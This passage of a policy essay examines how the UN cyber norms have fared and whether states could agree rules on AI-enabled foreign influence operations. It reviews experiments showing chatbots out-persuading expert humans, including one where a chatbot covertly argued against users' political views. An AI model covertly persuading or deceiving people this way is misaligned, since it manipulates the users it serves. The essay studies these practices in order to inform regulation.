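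The American delegate called on states not to attack critical infrastructure, then in the same speech replied to Iran, which had just listed the attacks it had suffered: "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing." The remark contained no denial and no appeal to an exception, though it was not quite an admission. According to the same United Nations transcript, China's delegate complained that "a certain country" had broken the "taboo on cyber warfare" and promised to take all necessary measures to protect Chinese infrastructure.

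### SolarWinds and supply chains

The best-known test of norm (i), on supply chains, came in 2020, when hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates for Orion, a network-management program made by the Texan company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke further into the networks of nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies. In April 2021 President Biden imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats.

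The case against Moscow was weaker than it had been over NotPetya. The hackers stole information but destroyed nothing, and the norms do not cover spying. Norm (i) mostly concerns how governments protect supply chains at home. American agencies had also tampered with products. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted network equipment in transit to add hidden access. In 2020, The Washington Post reported that the CIA had secretly co-owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, for decades.

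Russia now uses the subject to criticize others. In July 2026 its delegate complained of secret access that developers build for intelligence agencies, and of the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 in an Israeli operation against the militant group Hezbollah. Governments tend to describe their own tampering as intelligence work and their rivals' as a threat to trade, and the norm's wording is loose enough to allow this.

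### Criminals a government leaves alone

Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's computers and demand payment, have tested norm (c), on the misuse of a state's territory, more than anyone. Many work from Russia, where the authorities have generally left them alone as long as they attack foreigners. In May 2021 gangs forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast, and severely disrupted Ireland's health service.

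Biden raised the matter with Vladimir Putin in Geneva that June and handed him a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure he wanted off limits. The two governments set up expert talks. In July, after another gang, REvil, attacked around a thousand businesses through the software firm Kaseya, Biden told Putin he expected Russia to act. REvil's websites soon went offline. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, arrested fourteen alleged members and said it had done so at Washington's request.

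The talks ended six weeks later, when Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022 a Russian official said the Americans had closed the channel. As with the bargain over commercial hacking, a threat and a summit produced some compliance until the wider relationship collapsed. The episode also showed that Moscow could find and arrest these criminals when it wanted to, which makes it harder for Russia to plead ignorance under a norm that depends on what a government knows.

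In a text published in July 2026 by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU said that Russia used hacktivists, companies and criminals to attack European countries, a more serious accusation than tolerating such groups. The EU said that "using and encouraging proxies" was contrary to the norms on territory and critical infrastructure. Russia replied that its accusers had offered no evidence and had not used the directory of official contacts that the UN set up for such incidents.

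Cyberattacks also harm countries outside the dispute. Ransomware caused a national emergency in Costa Rica in 2022. In June 2025 an attack encrypted Tonga's national health records and forced its hospitals to use pen and paper.

### The quieter norms

States have more readily followed the norms on helping one another and looking after their own systems. Partners helped Tonga restore its hospitals, in line with norm (h), and Australia and New Zealand joined Tonga in blaming a ransomware affiliate. Oman has written all eleven norms into its national cyber policies. Botswana has passed a cybersecurity act, and Nauru is drafting one. Such governments lose little influence by taking these steps, since few of them have offensive operations to give up, and they gain useful protection.

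Norm (d), on cooperation against crime, now has a treaty, the UN cybercrime convention, which more than sixty states signed in Hanoi in October 2025. Such cooperation works mainly between governments that already trust each other. Norm (e), on respect for rights online, has fared worse. In July 2026 Algeria complained that governments use commercial spyware against journalists, diplomats and lawyers, and Portugal complained that foreign states harass dissidents on its territory.

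States have a mixed record on norm (j), which covers software flaws. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft's Windows secret for years and warned the company only after someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. The tool leaked in 2017, and the makers of NotPetya built it into their program. Since 2021 China has required companies to report new flaws to its government within 48 hours, which can let the government's hackers learn of them before the public does.

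### Limits that have mostly held

Few breaches of norm (k), which protects emergency response teams, are known. In July 2026, Türkiye and Malawi told the UN they were concerned about attacks on the teams, but did not name a culprit. In 2024, hackers broke into two systems at the US agency that houses the American response team, and the agency did not say publicly who the hackers were.

The norm may deserve some credit, since diplomats often compare response teams to medics. But attackers have little reason to damage a response team's systems. They can steal its information about unrepaired flaws without doing so, and destroying its computers would draw attention to the intruder and leave the victim's infrastructure working.

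States also seem to observe two limits that are not among the eleven norms. They seem to have avoided corrupting the records of major banks, and there is no public evidence that a state has disrupted another's nuclear command, the system through which leaders control nuclear weapons. Evidence of their motives is rare, but some exists for banks. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to The New York Times, American planners prepared to hack into foreign banks and freeze Saddam Hussein's accounts. The Bush administration dropped the plan because officials feared that the damage would spread to banks in the Middle East, Europe and perhaps the United States. No norm on the subject existed, so fear of harming themselves better explains why states have held back.

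The exceptions support this explanation. North Korea, which has little stake in world finance, used forged payment instructions to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. In June 2025 a group that many researchers link to Israel claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most international banking, so an attack there was unlikely to harm the attacker's own side.

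Nuclear command is harder to judge because neither attacker nor victim would be likely to publicise a breach. The closest known cases fall short of that. In 2017 The New York Times reported an American programme to sabotage North Korean missile tests by electronic means. In July 2025 hackers who exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software reached the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads, but not the launch systems. Leaders have an obvious reason to leave launch systems alone, since a government that loses contact with its missiles may think it is under attack. The lack of known breaches could reflect either restraint or successful secrecy.

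### How rivalry shaped the UN talks

The first serious diplomatic failure after 2015 came in June 2017, when a new group of experts ended its final meeting without a report, four days before the NotPetya malware began to spread. The American expert wanted the report to confirm that the right of self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war apply to hacking. Cuba's expert refused, arguing that this would turn cyberspace into a battlefield, and Russia and China shared much of the objection. American conduct made the objection more persuasive, because governments that knew about Stuxnet could take the proposal as a request for permission to carry out similar attacks.

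In late 2018 Russia and the United States sponsored rival resolutions, and the General Assembly passed both. From 2019 a working group proposed by Russia and open to every member state met alongside a US-backed group of 25 experts. Both groups reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, although the split could have produced two competing sets of rules. The expert group finished in May, six weeks after the United States had punished Russia over the SolarWinds hack.

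A second open working group then met through the invasion of Ukraine and the discovery of Volt Typhoon, and it too ended in consensus, in July 2025. Members added ransomware to their agreed list of threats in 2023 and commercial hacking tools in 2024, but they added no norms, so the norms were the same as they had been ten years earlier. According to RUSI, proposals for new norms on matters such as AI and election interference exposed divisions, and many of their supporters also wanted a binding treaty. To balance the text, negotiators set aside a widely supported checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing norms. Russia and its partners were disappointed that the group's final report did not do more for new norms, and the United States distanced itself from passages on gender and development, according to Digital Watch.

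The permanent Global Mechanism's organisational meeting in March 2026 ended without an agreed agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. States had settled the agenda by the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, but then argued over who could appoint the co-facilitators of its two working groups. China objected that the chair had appointed them without consensus. The groups are due to first meet from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

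Any state can block a decision, and a single objection is enough to exclude an outside organisation. Governments used such objections to exclude 50 of the 92 organisations that applied, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). Russia blocked some Western applicants, and Estonia blocked the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which it accused of supporting Russian hacking.

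In July each camp cited its rivals' behaviour as grounds for a position it already held. The American delegate said a binding agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account, reports that Russia pressed for binding agreements. France regretted that the promoters of a treaty were the first to violate the UN Charter. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, thinks that great-power rivalry and new technology have outpaced the work on norms. That is true of efforts to write new rules and to check compliance with the old ones. But governments still repeat the old rules despite their rivalry, since they give up nothing by doing so.

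### Citing a norm and keeping it

Defenders argue that the norms give governments a shared language for accusations. In April 2025 France publicly blamed a state for hacking for the first time, naming Russian military intelligence and referring to the UN norms. Czechia also referred to the norms a month later, when it accused China of breaking into its foreign ministry's network. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at RUSI, cites both cases as evidence that states use the framework.

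The language also shapes how governments argue afterwards. When Russia complained in July 2026 that its accusers had no proof, it cited a General Assembly resolution under which states should substantiate such accusations. France answered that it had followed the norms and exhausted the proper channels before going public, and Germany said it had raised the matter with Moscow directly. All three accepted that there is a proper way to accuse a state but disagreed about whether the accusers had followed it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would call this applicatory contestation, the kind less likely to weaken a norm.

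Critics judge the norms by how states behave. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, calls the norms near-truisms that can seem "so routinely flouted" as to undermine faith in the whole process. He thinks that all three prohibitions are in trouble, that pre-positioning and cybercrime have got worse since 2015, and that sheltering criminals has done little harm to Russia's reputation. His best argument is that diplomats negotiate the norms, while soldiers and intelligence officers defend their freedom to operate or ignore the text. He would put more effort into pressuring states that misbehave.

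Devanny is right about compliance, and the defenders are right about reactions. Devanny does, however, group the ban on harming response teams with two norms that have fared much worse. By the measures Schmidt and Sikkink applied to torture, the cyber norms do well on stated belief and are improving on reactions and institutions, but do badly on compliance. No court enforces them, whereas fear of the courts did much to protect the torture ban. Katherine Getao, a researcher at DiploFoundation, said in Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy* (2025) that it remained to be seen whether the UN talks had tempered any conflict.

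Reactions also follow alliances. At the same July meeting, France, Germany and Poland all spoke after Iran and accused only Russia, while Iran accused only the United States and Israel. Criticism of an ally, such as European officials' objections to American torture, would be better evidence that a government believes in the norm it cites.

### What the survivors have in common

The table sets out the record for each norm, followed by the two unwritten limits.

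| Norm or limit | Main known or alleged breaches | Reactions | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Cooperate on stability | Rivals block one another's proposals | Mutual blame | Weak, though states have set up a contact directory and a permanent forum |
| (b) Weigh the evidence after an incident | Russia says its accusers show no proof | France and Germany say they raised cases privately first | Both sides accept it and dispute how it applies |
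| (c) Do not harbour attackers | Ransomware gangs and proxies in Russia | US-Russia talks in 2021; EU and British sanctions in 2026 | Broken routinely |
| (d) Cooperate against crime | US-Russia channel closed in 2022 | UN cybercrime convention | Works between friendly states |
| (e) Respect rights online | Spyware used on journalists and dissidents | Complaints from Algeria, Portugal and others | Broken widely |
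| (f) Do not damage critical infrastructure | Ukraine's grid, NotPetya, Poland; alleged US and Israeli attacks on Iran; Chinese pre-positioning, if it counts | Indictments, sanctions and counter-accusations | Endorsed by all, broken often |
| (g) Protect your own infrastructure | Neglect more than breach | New national laws | Growing |
| (h) Help victims who ask | Few known refusals | Partners helped Tonga | Mostly kept between friendly states |
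| (i) Secure supply chains | SolarWinds, if espionage counts; NSA tampering; the Lebanon pagers | US sanctions in 2021 | Little restraint on spies |
| (j) Report software flaws | NSA's stolen Windows tool; China's early-access rule | Protests from industry | Kept in part |
| (k) Spare emergency response teams | Few, none clearly traced to a state | Little needed | Mostly kept |
| Unwritten: spare financial records | Bank Sepah, if a state was behind it | Few | Holds between major economies |
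| Unwritten: spare nuclear command | None known | None known | Seems to hold; hard to verify |

How firmly states endorse a norm predicts very little about whether they follow it. Every UN member backs norm (f) as firmly as norm (k), yet states break norm (f) far more often, and the two unwritten limits seem to have outlasted several written norms. Clear wording does not explain the difference either, because the attack on Ukraine's grid was clearly the kind of act the experts had meant. Nor does the strength of reactions to violations, which has been greatest over infrastructure, where compliance is among the worst.

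A better predictor is what a capable state expects to gain from a breach, compared with the harm it expects in return. An attacker gains little by disabling a response team. Corrupting bank records could help in a war but could also damage the attacker's own economy, and a strike on nuclear command could start a war that nobody wants. Causing blackouts is useful and, against a weaker country, fairly safe for the attacker. The breaches of norm (f) follow this pattern closely. Russia attacked Ukraine and, according to Western governments, Poland, and the United States is accused of attacking Venezuela and Iran. No leading state is known to have cut off another's power, although each accuses a rival of preparing to.

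This last pattern gives some support to Fischerkeller and Harknett, who expect rivals to learn tacit limits from each other's conduct. Mutual vulnerability seems to keep the leading states from using their access, but not from acquiring it. The evidence cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that they have had no occasion to use it because they have not been at war with one another. It is also easy to infer motives from results, since whenever a limit holds, one can say that nobody wanted to break it. The abandoned plan against Saddam Hussein's bank accounts matters because the officials had both a motive and the means, and held back for fear of the damage.

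The norms have probably been most useful to governments that had little to gain from breaking them, such as Oman's, and to victims looking for grounds to protest. Leading states clearly expect to gain from deceiving foreign publics, so a norm against AI deception would initially resemble norm (f) more than norm (k). Its success would depend on whether those states came to fear similar deception of their own publics, or the consequences of getting caught.

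## Why persuasion is harder to regulate than hacking

Comparing a norm against AI deception with norm (f), on critical infrastructure, assumes that misleading a foreign public is much like cutting off its electricity. States do both in secret, often through contractors, and seldom admit to either. But nearly all the differences between the two make persuasion harder to restrain, so states would probably achieve less on AI deception than they have under the eleven norms.

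### Machines and speakers

A government can repair the flaw a hacker uses, block the traffic or seize the server without silencing anyone. To stop a foreign influence operation, it usually has to remove posts, and some of them may come from its own citizens, who have a right to express mistaken views.

Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe in *Puppets or partners?* how hard it can be to separate an influence operation from ordinary speech. In what they call cyborg propaganda, an organiser sends an instruction to an app, AI rewrites the message in each member's own style, and thousands of real people post their versions with a couple of taps. Parts of this are already on sale. LogiVote, a campaign platform with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, writes a different comment for each user to post.

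If a foreign intelligence service secretly paid for such an app, it would need no fake accounts, and most of the people posting would probably agree with what they posted. Kunst and colleagues argue that the first legal question is whether this is fraud or speech. A government has no grounds for removing the posts if they are speech, and catching the individuals involved would take mass surveillance if this is fraud. They would leave the individuals alone and treat the app's operator as a political committee, which has to disclose who is behind it.

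States could apply the same idea to one another and promise not to hide their sponsorship of political speech abroad, whatever the speech says. That would avoid most arguments about truth and opinion. But investigators find sponsorship the hardest fact to establish. Even though OpenAI could read what the Dark Clark operators typed into ChatGPT, it found only signs of who was behind them.

### Counting the damage

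After hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2015, engineers could count the substations and customers affected. Nobody has a comparable figure for the effect of Russia's interference in the 2016 American presidential election. Its best-documented part was Project Lakhta, which Faesen and colleagues describe as a state-sanctioned effort aimed at audiences in the United States, the EU, Ukraine and Russia itself. Staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory", posed as American activists and campaigned for and against candidates. The US Justice Department put the project's budget at $35 million between January 2016 and June 2018, and some accounts had tens of thousands of followers. Those numbers measure effort and reach, but scholars still disagree about whether the posts changed how anyone voted.

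Kunst and colleagues think regulation need not wait for that proof, because AI removes the obstacles that used to make coordinated campaigns expensive and easy to spot. This is a reasonable basis for a domestic law but a weaker one for a norm between states, which depends on other governments reacting to a breach. A state that cannot show how a campaign harmed it will have trouble persuading them to impose sanctions, and the accused state can reply that voters made up their own minds. Influence operations are also hard to fit under the coercion test in international law, since people remain free to reject what they read.

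### Unequal exposure

Mutual vulnerability seems to have helped keep the United States, China and Russia from switching off one another's power. All three depend on electricity in much the same way, but they differ in how they depend on open debate. A Russian operator can open an account on X and address Americans within minutes, while China blocks most large foreign platforms and Russia has blocked several since 2022.

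The Russian and Chinese governments also feel threatened. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) reports that Russian lawmakers have described the internet as a force that breaks down borders and can destroy national security. *The UN Struggles to Make Progress on Securing Cyberspace* (Basu, Poetranto and Lau, 2021) notes that Xi Jinping complained of "internet hegemony" and foreign interference at a conference in China in 2015. These governments' fears include open and accurate reporting, whereas Western governments mostly fear messages that are false or come from a hidden source. Each side would gladly ban what it fears, but that would mean asking its rival to give up something the rival considers legitimate.

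An incident in the spring of 2015 shows how far apart they were. In *Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter* (2015), Painter, then the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, told a US Senate subcommittee about reports that China had used a new capability to block internet users around the world from content hosted outside China. One target was GitHub, a site for software developers that also hosted tools for getting around Chinese censorship. Painter considered this a cyberattack that interfered with free expression in the United States, but an official who regards hostile content as an attack could have called it self-defence.

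### Two codes of conduct

The argument over what counts as the offence began well before 2015. In 1999 Russia sent the UN a list of threats to "international information security", including "unauthorized transboundary influence through information". McKune traces this thinking to the generals of FAPSI, Russia's electronic intelligence agency. One of them, the former KGB officer Vladislav Sherstyuk, later oversaw the drafting of the country's information security doctrine. Russia's proposals made no progress at the UN, but they had more success in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes Russia, China and several Central Asian states. Its members adopted a plan of action in 2007 and a formal agreement in 2009, then took the idea back to the UN.

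In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011) with eleven pledges. One would have states cooperate in "curbing dissemination of information" that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Another would have them respect people's freedom to seek and share information as long as people comply with national laws.

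The code's pledge on dissemination does not distinguish true information from false, or open sponsors from hidden ones. It would cover a deepfake of an Uzbek minister taking a bribe, but also an accurate foreign report about a real bribe. It also commits governments to curbing what anybody spreads, whereas a norm against influence operations would only need them to restrain themselves. *On the cyber-reputation of governments* reads the code as an attempt to protect governments' reputations from compromising information.

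In January 2015 the four original sponsors, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, sent the UN a revised version (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 January 2015*, 2015). They dropped the proviso about national laws and referred to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though McKune points out that they quoted mainly its permitted restrictions on speech. They also cut a pledge not to spread "information weapons", which Washington had criticised because the same technology has peaceful uses. In a new paragraph, they proposed that states reduce the risk of conflict by exchanging information about their strategies.

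The revision also contained a pledge by states not to use ICTs to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability. This comes closer to a rule against influence operations than anything in the eleven norms. But the text did not define interference, so Moscow could have applied the pledge to the Voice of America as easily as Washington could to Russian trolls.

### Why Western governments refused

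According to Just Security's *International Cyber Governance*, the United States rejected the 2011 code because it seemed to deny that existing international law applied to cyberspace, called for more government control over the internet, and made limits on free expression look legitimate. The 2015 version did little to answer the first objection. It cited a 2013 report by UN experts but left out their conclusion that international law applies to cyberspace.

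Britain explained its refusal most fully, in a 2013 reply that the United Nations published. It preferred the word "cybersecurity", by which it meant protecting the confidentiality, availability and integrity of information. It rejected "information security" as a label for a doctrine that treats information itself as a threat, because governments could use the doctrine to justify restricting speech more than human rights law allows. It also thought that treaties and codes work only after a long effort to reach shared understandings.

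Under this definition, a false video posted from an ordinary account does not threaten cybersecurity. Britain had good reasons for keeping censorship out of the talks, but that choice also kept out foreign deception. The UK government repeated its position in almost the same words in 2017, after Russia interfered in the American election. It listed "hybrid attacks", in which states combine hacking with other methods, among its growing concerns, but evidently still thought a rule on content would do more harm than having none.

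The code's sponsors saw the refusal as self-interested. After a UN telecommunications conference in Dubai in 2012, the Russian representative, Andrey Krutskikh, accused other governments of trying to keep their advantages. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the charge more plausible. Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia’s Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, thought the sponsors had probably given up on Western governments and were courting developing and middle-income countries, which wanted the internet's economic benefits but feared its disruptive power. McKune reports that China also cited the code when other governments accused it of hacking, as if proposing rules showed good faith.

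Most Western critics agreed with the refusal. McKune warned that the sponsors might present other governments' silence as consensus. *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* (2015), a Canadian paper advocating more diplomacy on hacking, still called the code problematic and potentially divisive.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy scholars at Georgia Tech, accused both sides of inconsistency after 2016. It said Russia had broken a norm that Russia itself had proposed. It also said Americans who called Russian posts an attack had accepted the code's premise that foreign information is a security threat and that governments should control it. The group quoted phrases from Russia's 1999 list as if they were in the code, but the code's wording supports the charge against Russia just as well.

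The charge against Western governments is partly right. During the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command took the Internet Research Agency offline for several days. Faesen and colleagues, drawing on the cyber scholar Alexander Klimburg, argue that the operation implied that a state may hack whatever it considers fake news. Russia and China could use the same reasoning to justify hacking foreign newspapers and charities.

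That November, France passed a law against false news in elections. According to Faesen and colleagues, it applies only to news that is manifestly false, is spread deliberately and on a massive scale, and disturbs the peace or compromises the vote. The code contained no such tests. But the law also lets the broadcasting authority suspend channels under foreign state influence that harm France's "fundamental interests", a phrase almost as vague as the code's "stability". French courts can review the authority's actions, which is more protection than a broadcaster could expect in most of the states that sponsored the code.

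### Speech offences in the cybercrime convention

The UN cybercrime convention is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between regulating hacking and regulating speech, because the same governments negotiated over both in a single text. Painter warned in 2015 that China and Russia wanted such a treaty as "a vehicle for controlling speech". Russia's 2021 draft supported that warning, since it listed extremism and incitement to subversive activity alongside hacking.

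The General Assembly adopted the final text of the UN cybercrime convention in December 2024. It requires states to criminalise breaking into computers and interfering with data, but it leaves out the political offences Russia had proposed. Its content offences cover child sexual abuse and intimate images shared without consent. Governments could agree on hacking and a few kinds of non-political content, but not on subversion.

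The convention leaves out the political offences, but it lets governments request electronic evidence from one another about any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes criticism that severely could therefore request evidence against its critics, though others may refuse. According to The Record, the State Department signed a Freedom Online Coalition statement in which the signatories acknowledged a possible threat to journalists, human rights defenders and diaspora communities. They said they were focused on preventing governments from using the treaty to suppress conduct that human rights law protects. One critic told The Record that Washington should at least have abstained in the committee vote.

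The same thing happened in the UN's security talks. Basu and colleagues report that in the working group of 2019 to 2021, Russia and China sought more state control over the internet in the name of combating "false or distorted news", a phrase from the 1981 declaration on interference. Later proposals for norms on election interference and AI ran into the same division and the older dispute over a binding treaty. India, Indonesia, South Africa and other states that could have decided the outcome had mostly avoided committing themselves.

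### Bargains over propaganda

The 1936 broadcasting convention and the 1981 declaration both restricted messages based on their content. Someone therefore had to judge whether a message broke the rules, and no government was likely to accept a rival as the judge.

Faesen and colleagues propose a norm against concealment, limited to elections. It would prohibit secret funding, hacking and campaigns that hide their sponsor. A state could still support a foreign candidate openly, broadcast propaganda under its own name and pay foreign organisations if it declared the money. RT could therefore continue, as could the National Endowment for Democracy, an American body that funds civil society abroad. They link the norm to the rule of non-intervention, which they partly trace to an article of the UN Charter on the use of force, although customary law is a sounder basis for that rule.

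The first step comes from Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations, who suggested in 2020 that Washington unilaterally ban covert election interference, as an executive order already bans American intelligence agencies from taking part in assassinations. The United States would then win over its allies and open talks with Russia, where it would formally promise to abstain, even if it was already abstaining, so that Moscow could present the deal at home as a victory.

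This plan copies the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, in which Washington asked China to follow a rule that Washington believed it already followed itself. That could be true again, because most American interference in foreign elections since the Cold War has been open, according to research that Faesen and colleagues cite. A ban on all covert influence would demand much more. It would have prohibited the Pentagon's secret campaign against the Chinese vaccine, which the narrower rule would not cover because the campaign had nothing to do with an election.

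Moscow would have less reason to agree. Faesen and colleagues expect authoritarian governments to prefer a ban on all interference, which would stop Western support for civil society and even public criticism. Their proposal would protect that criticism and take away the covert methods that Russia relies on. In 2015 the threat of sanctions made a similarly one-sided rule acceptable to China. Russia has been under heavy sanctions since 2022, so Washington would probably have to offer to ease them.

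A ban by executive order would also depend on its definitions. The ban on assassination has lasted for decades, but presidents of both parties have held that it does not cover killing a terrorist leader in self-defence. A future president could similarly decide that a covert campaign to defend an ally's democracy was not interference.

### Will AI follow the path of hacking?

In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, Deeks (2023) rejects the popular analogy with nuclear weapons and predicts that rules for AI in national security, a broader field than influence operations, will develop as rules for hostile cyber operations have. Deeks expects that a global agreement on acceptable uses will be very hard to reach without an international crisis, and that most of the work will happen within states and among close allies. Small groups of like-minded governments would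 build tools that fit their values and use spying, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions against rivals who misuse theirs.

Deeks wrote about national-security AI in general, so deception is only a partial test of the argument. On deception, the forecast about global agreement has held up, and may even have been too optimistic. The eleven cyber norms were agreed without a great catastrophe beforehand, and every UN member has since endorsed them. States have produced nothing comparable on deceiving foreign publics; the Human Rights Council's resolutions come closest.

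The forecast about allies fits less well, because governments that agree about hacking often disagree about speech. They are split over whether disinformation can be coercive, and their practice differs too. Just before the French presidential vote of 2017, hackers leaked files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The electoral commission asked the media not to report the contents, and Faesen and colleagues found that most traditional outlets held back. An American commission making the same request would probably have been accused of censorship, and few newsrooms would have complied. A group of like-minded states on AI deception might therefore be smaller than the one on hacking, or agree on less.

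The methods Deeks lists also work differently against influence operations. After 2016 the United States used indictments, sanctions and a covert operation against the Internet Research Agency. A government can answer hacking with sanctions or prosecution without hacking anyone, but a covert response to an influence operation can easily become another influence operation. If allies answer deception with deception, each using methods it considers consistent with its values, they will reinforce the practice that a norm is supposed to stop.

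### Acts that might be separable from speech

The most promising rules would cover acts that outsiders can check against a record without judging anyone's opinion, and that most legal systems would treat as fraud even if no state were involved. It would also help if the leading states feared being targets of such acts.

Impersonating an official in a crisis meets these conditions best. The official can say whether the recording is genuine, and the right to free expression doesn't include issuing orders in a real defence minister's voice. Autocracies are vulnerable to such fakes too. Russia has already asked for legal rules on deepfakes of its foreign minister, and a fake order to mobilise or fire could endanger either side in a confrontation between nuclear powers. Deeks's exception for an international crisis may matter most here, since a fake that nearly started a war would frighten governments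 more than any smear of a Senate candidate has.

The rule would still need limits. Few armies would give up wartime ruses such as faking an enemy commander's orders. States might accept a ban that applied only outside armed conflict, or one that always protected messages between governments and anything about nuclear forces. The wording would have to exempt satire and cover only fakes meant to pass as real. Russia or the United States might also want to keep the option of planting a fake recording with a rival's leader, a case Byman and colleagues considered. A rule about crises would remove that option when it was most tempting.

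False voting information is also easy to check, because an election has an official date, polling places and results. A state has no legitimate reason to misstate these to another country's voters, and lawyers increasingly regard doing so as already unlawful. The weak point is reciprocity, because China holds no competitive national elections and would give up a method of interference for almost no protection in return. But Beijing has argued for years that no state should use the internet to interfere in another's affairs, so it would struggle to publicly refuse a promise not to spread false voting information.

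The same rule could cover forged emergency instructions that pretend to come from a health ministry, the police or a rescue service. Limiting the rule to forged official advice matters because a ban on false medical claims in general would revive the argument about who decides what is false. But the limited rule would not have covered the Pentagon's posts against the Chinese vaccine, which came from accounts posing as ordinary people. It also would not have covered the accounts that urged Iranians to go to Evin prison while Israel was bombing it, unless they had claimed to speak for the authorities.

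A ban on copying real news organisations would cover more of current practice, since the Matryoshka clips of fake celebrities used real outlets' logos. An outlet can confirm that it never published a clip. Governments would lose little by agreeing, because they could keep making the same claims under another name, but for the same reason the ban might change little.

Invented personas are much harder to regulate, though most known operations depend on them. Exiles and dissidents need false names, and Kunst and colleagues point out that AI could help people under censorship phrase their dissent safely. A rule that applied only to governments would avoid harming these people, and an intelligence service has no right to free expression of its own. But enforcing the rule would require proof that a government was behind the account. The United States would also have to support it, but US special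 operations forces have asked for software that creates invented personas.

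## What AI influence operations gain and what exposure costs

The United States and other leading states would more readily accept rules against invented personas and other methods of deception if those methods achieved little. A government gives up almost nothing by holding back if these operations fail, but a good deal if they work. Researchers have measured how persuasive AI can be in experiments, but they have much weaker evidence of what real campaigns achieve.

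### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with people who persuade professionally or competitively, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

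| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top lay performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate comparison, so it is not exactly comparable with the others. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about a point, which could be due to chance.

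The AI won mainly by writing more. It replied with about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

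The need to pass as human limits what AI adds to a covert operation. A fake American account on X that answered every objection instantly with 300 words of statistics would look like a bot. If the operator slowed the account down to seem human, it would lose its advantage over a good human debater, but the operator could still run any number of accounts that argue about as well as one, at very little cost.

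The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

However, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on giving was undetectable after about four and a half months. An intelligence service would therefore have to time its persuasion close to a vote or keep repeating it.

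*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Political advertisements usually change opinion very little, so they are a weak standard of comparison.

### Eight weeks in ordinary use

All these researchers recruited people to sit through an argument, which a foreign government usually cannot do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who did not have to listen. They built a chatbot platform, let registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

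For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of those groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also calculated that if a proposed payment of $1,500 a month had been on a ballot, the covert chatbot would have shifted 1 per cent of votes and the open conversation 21 per cent. The 1 per cent shift is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

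The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added prompts to the home page that steered people towards economics. Among users who did see it, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Some users also noticed, and they rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

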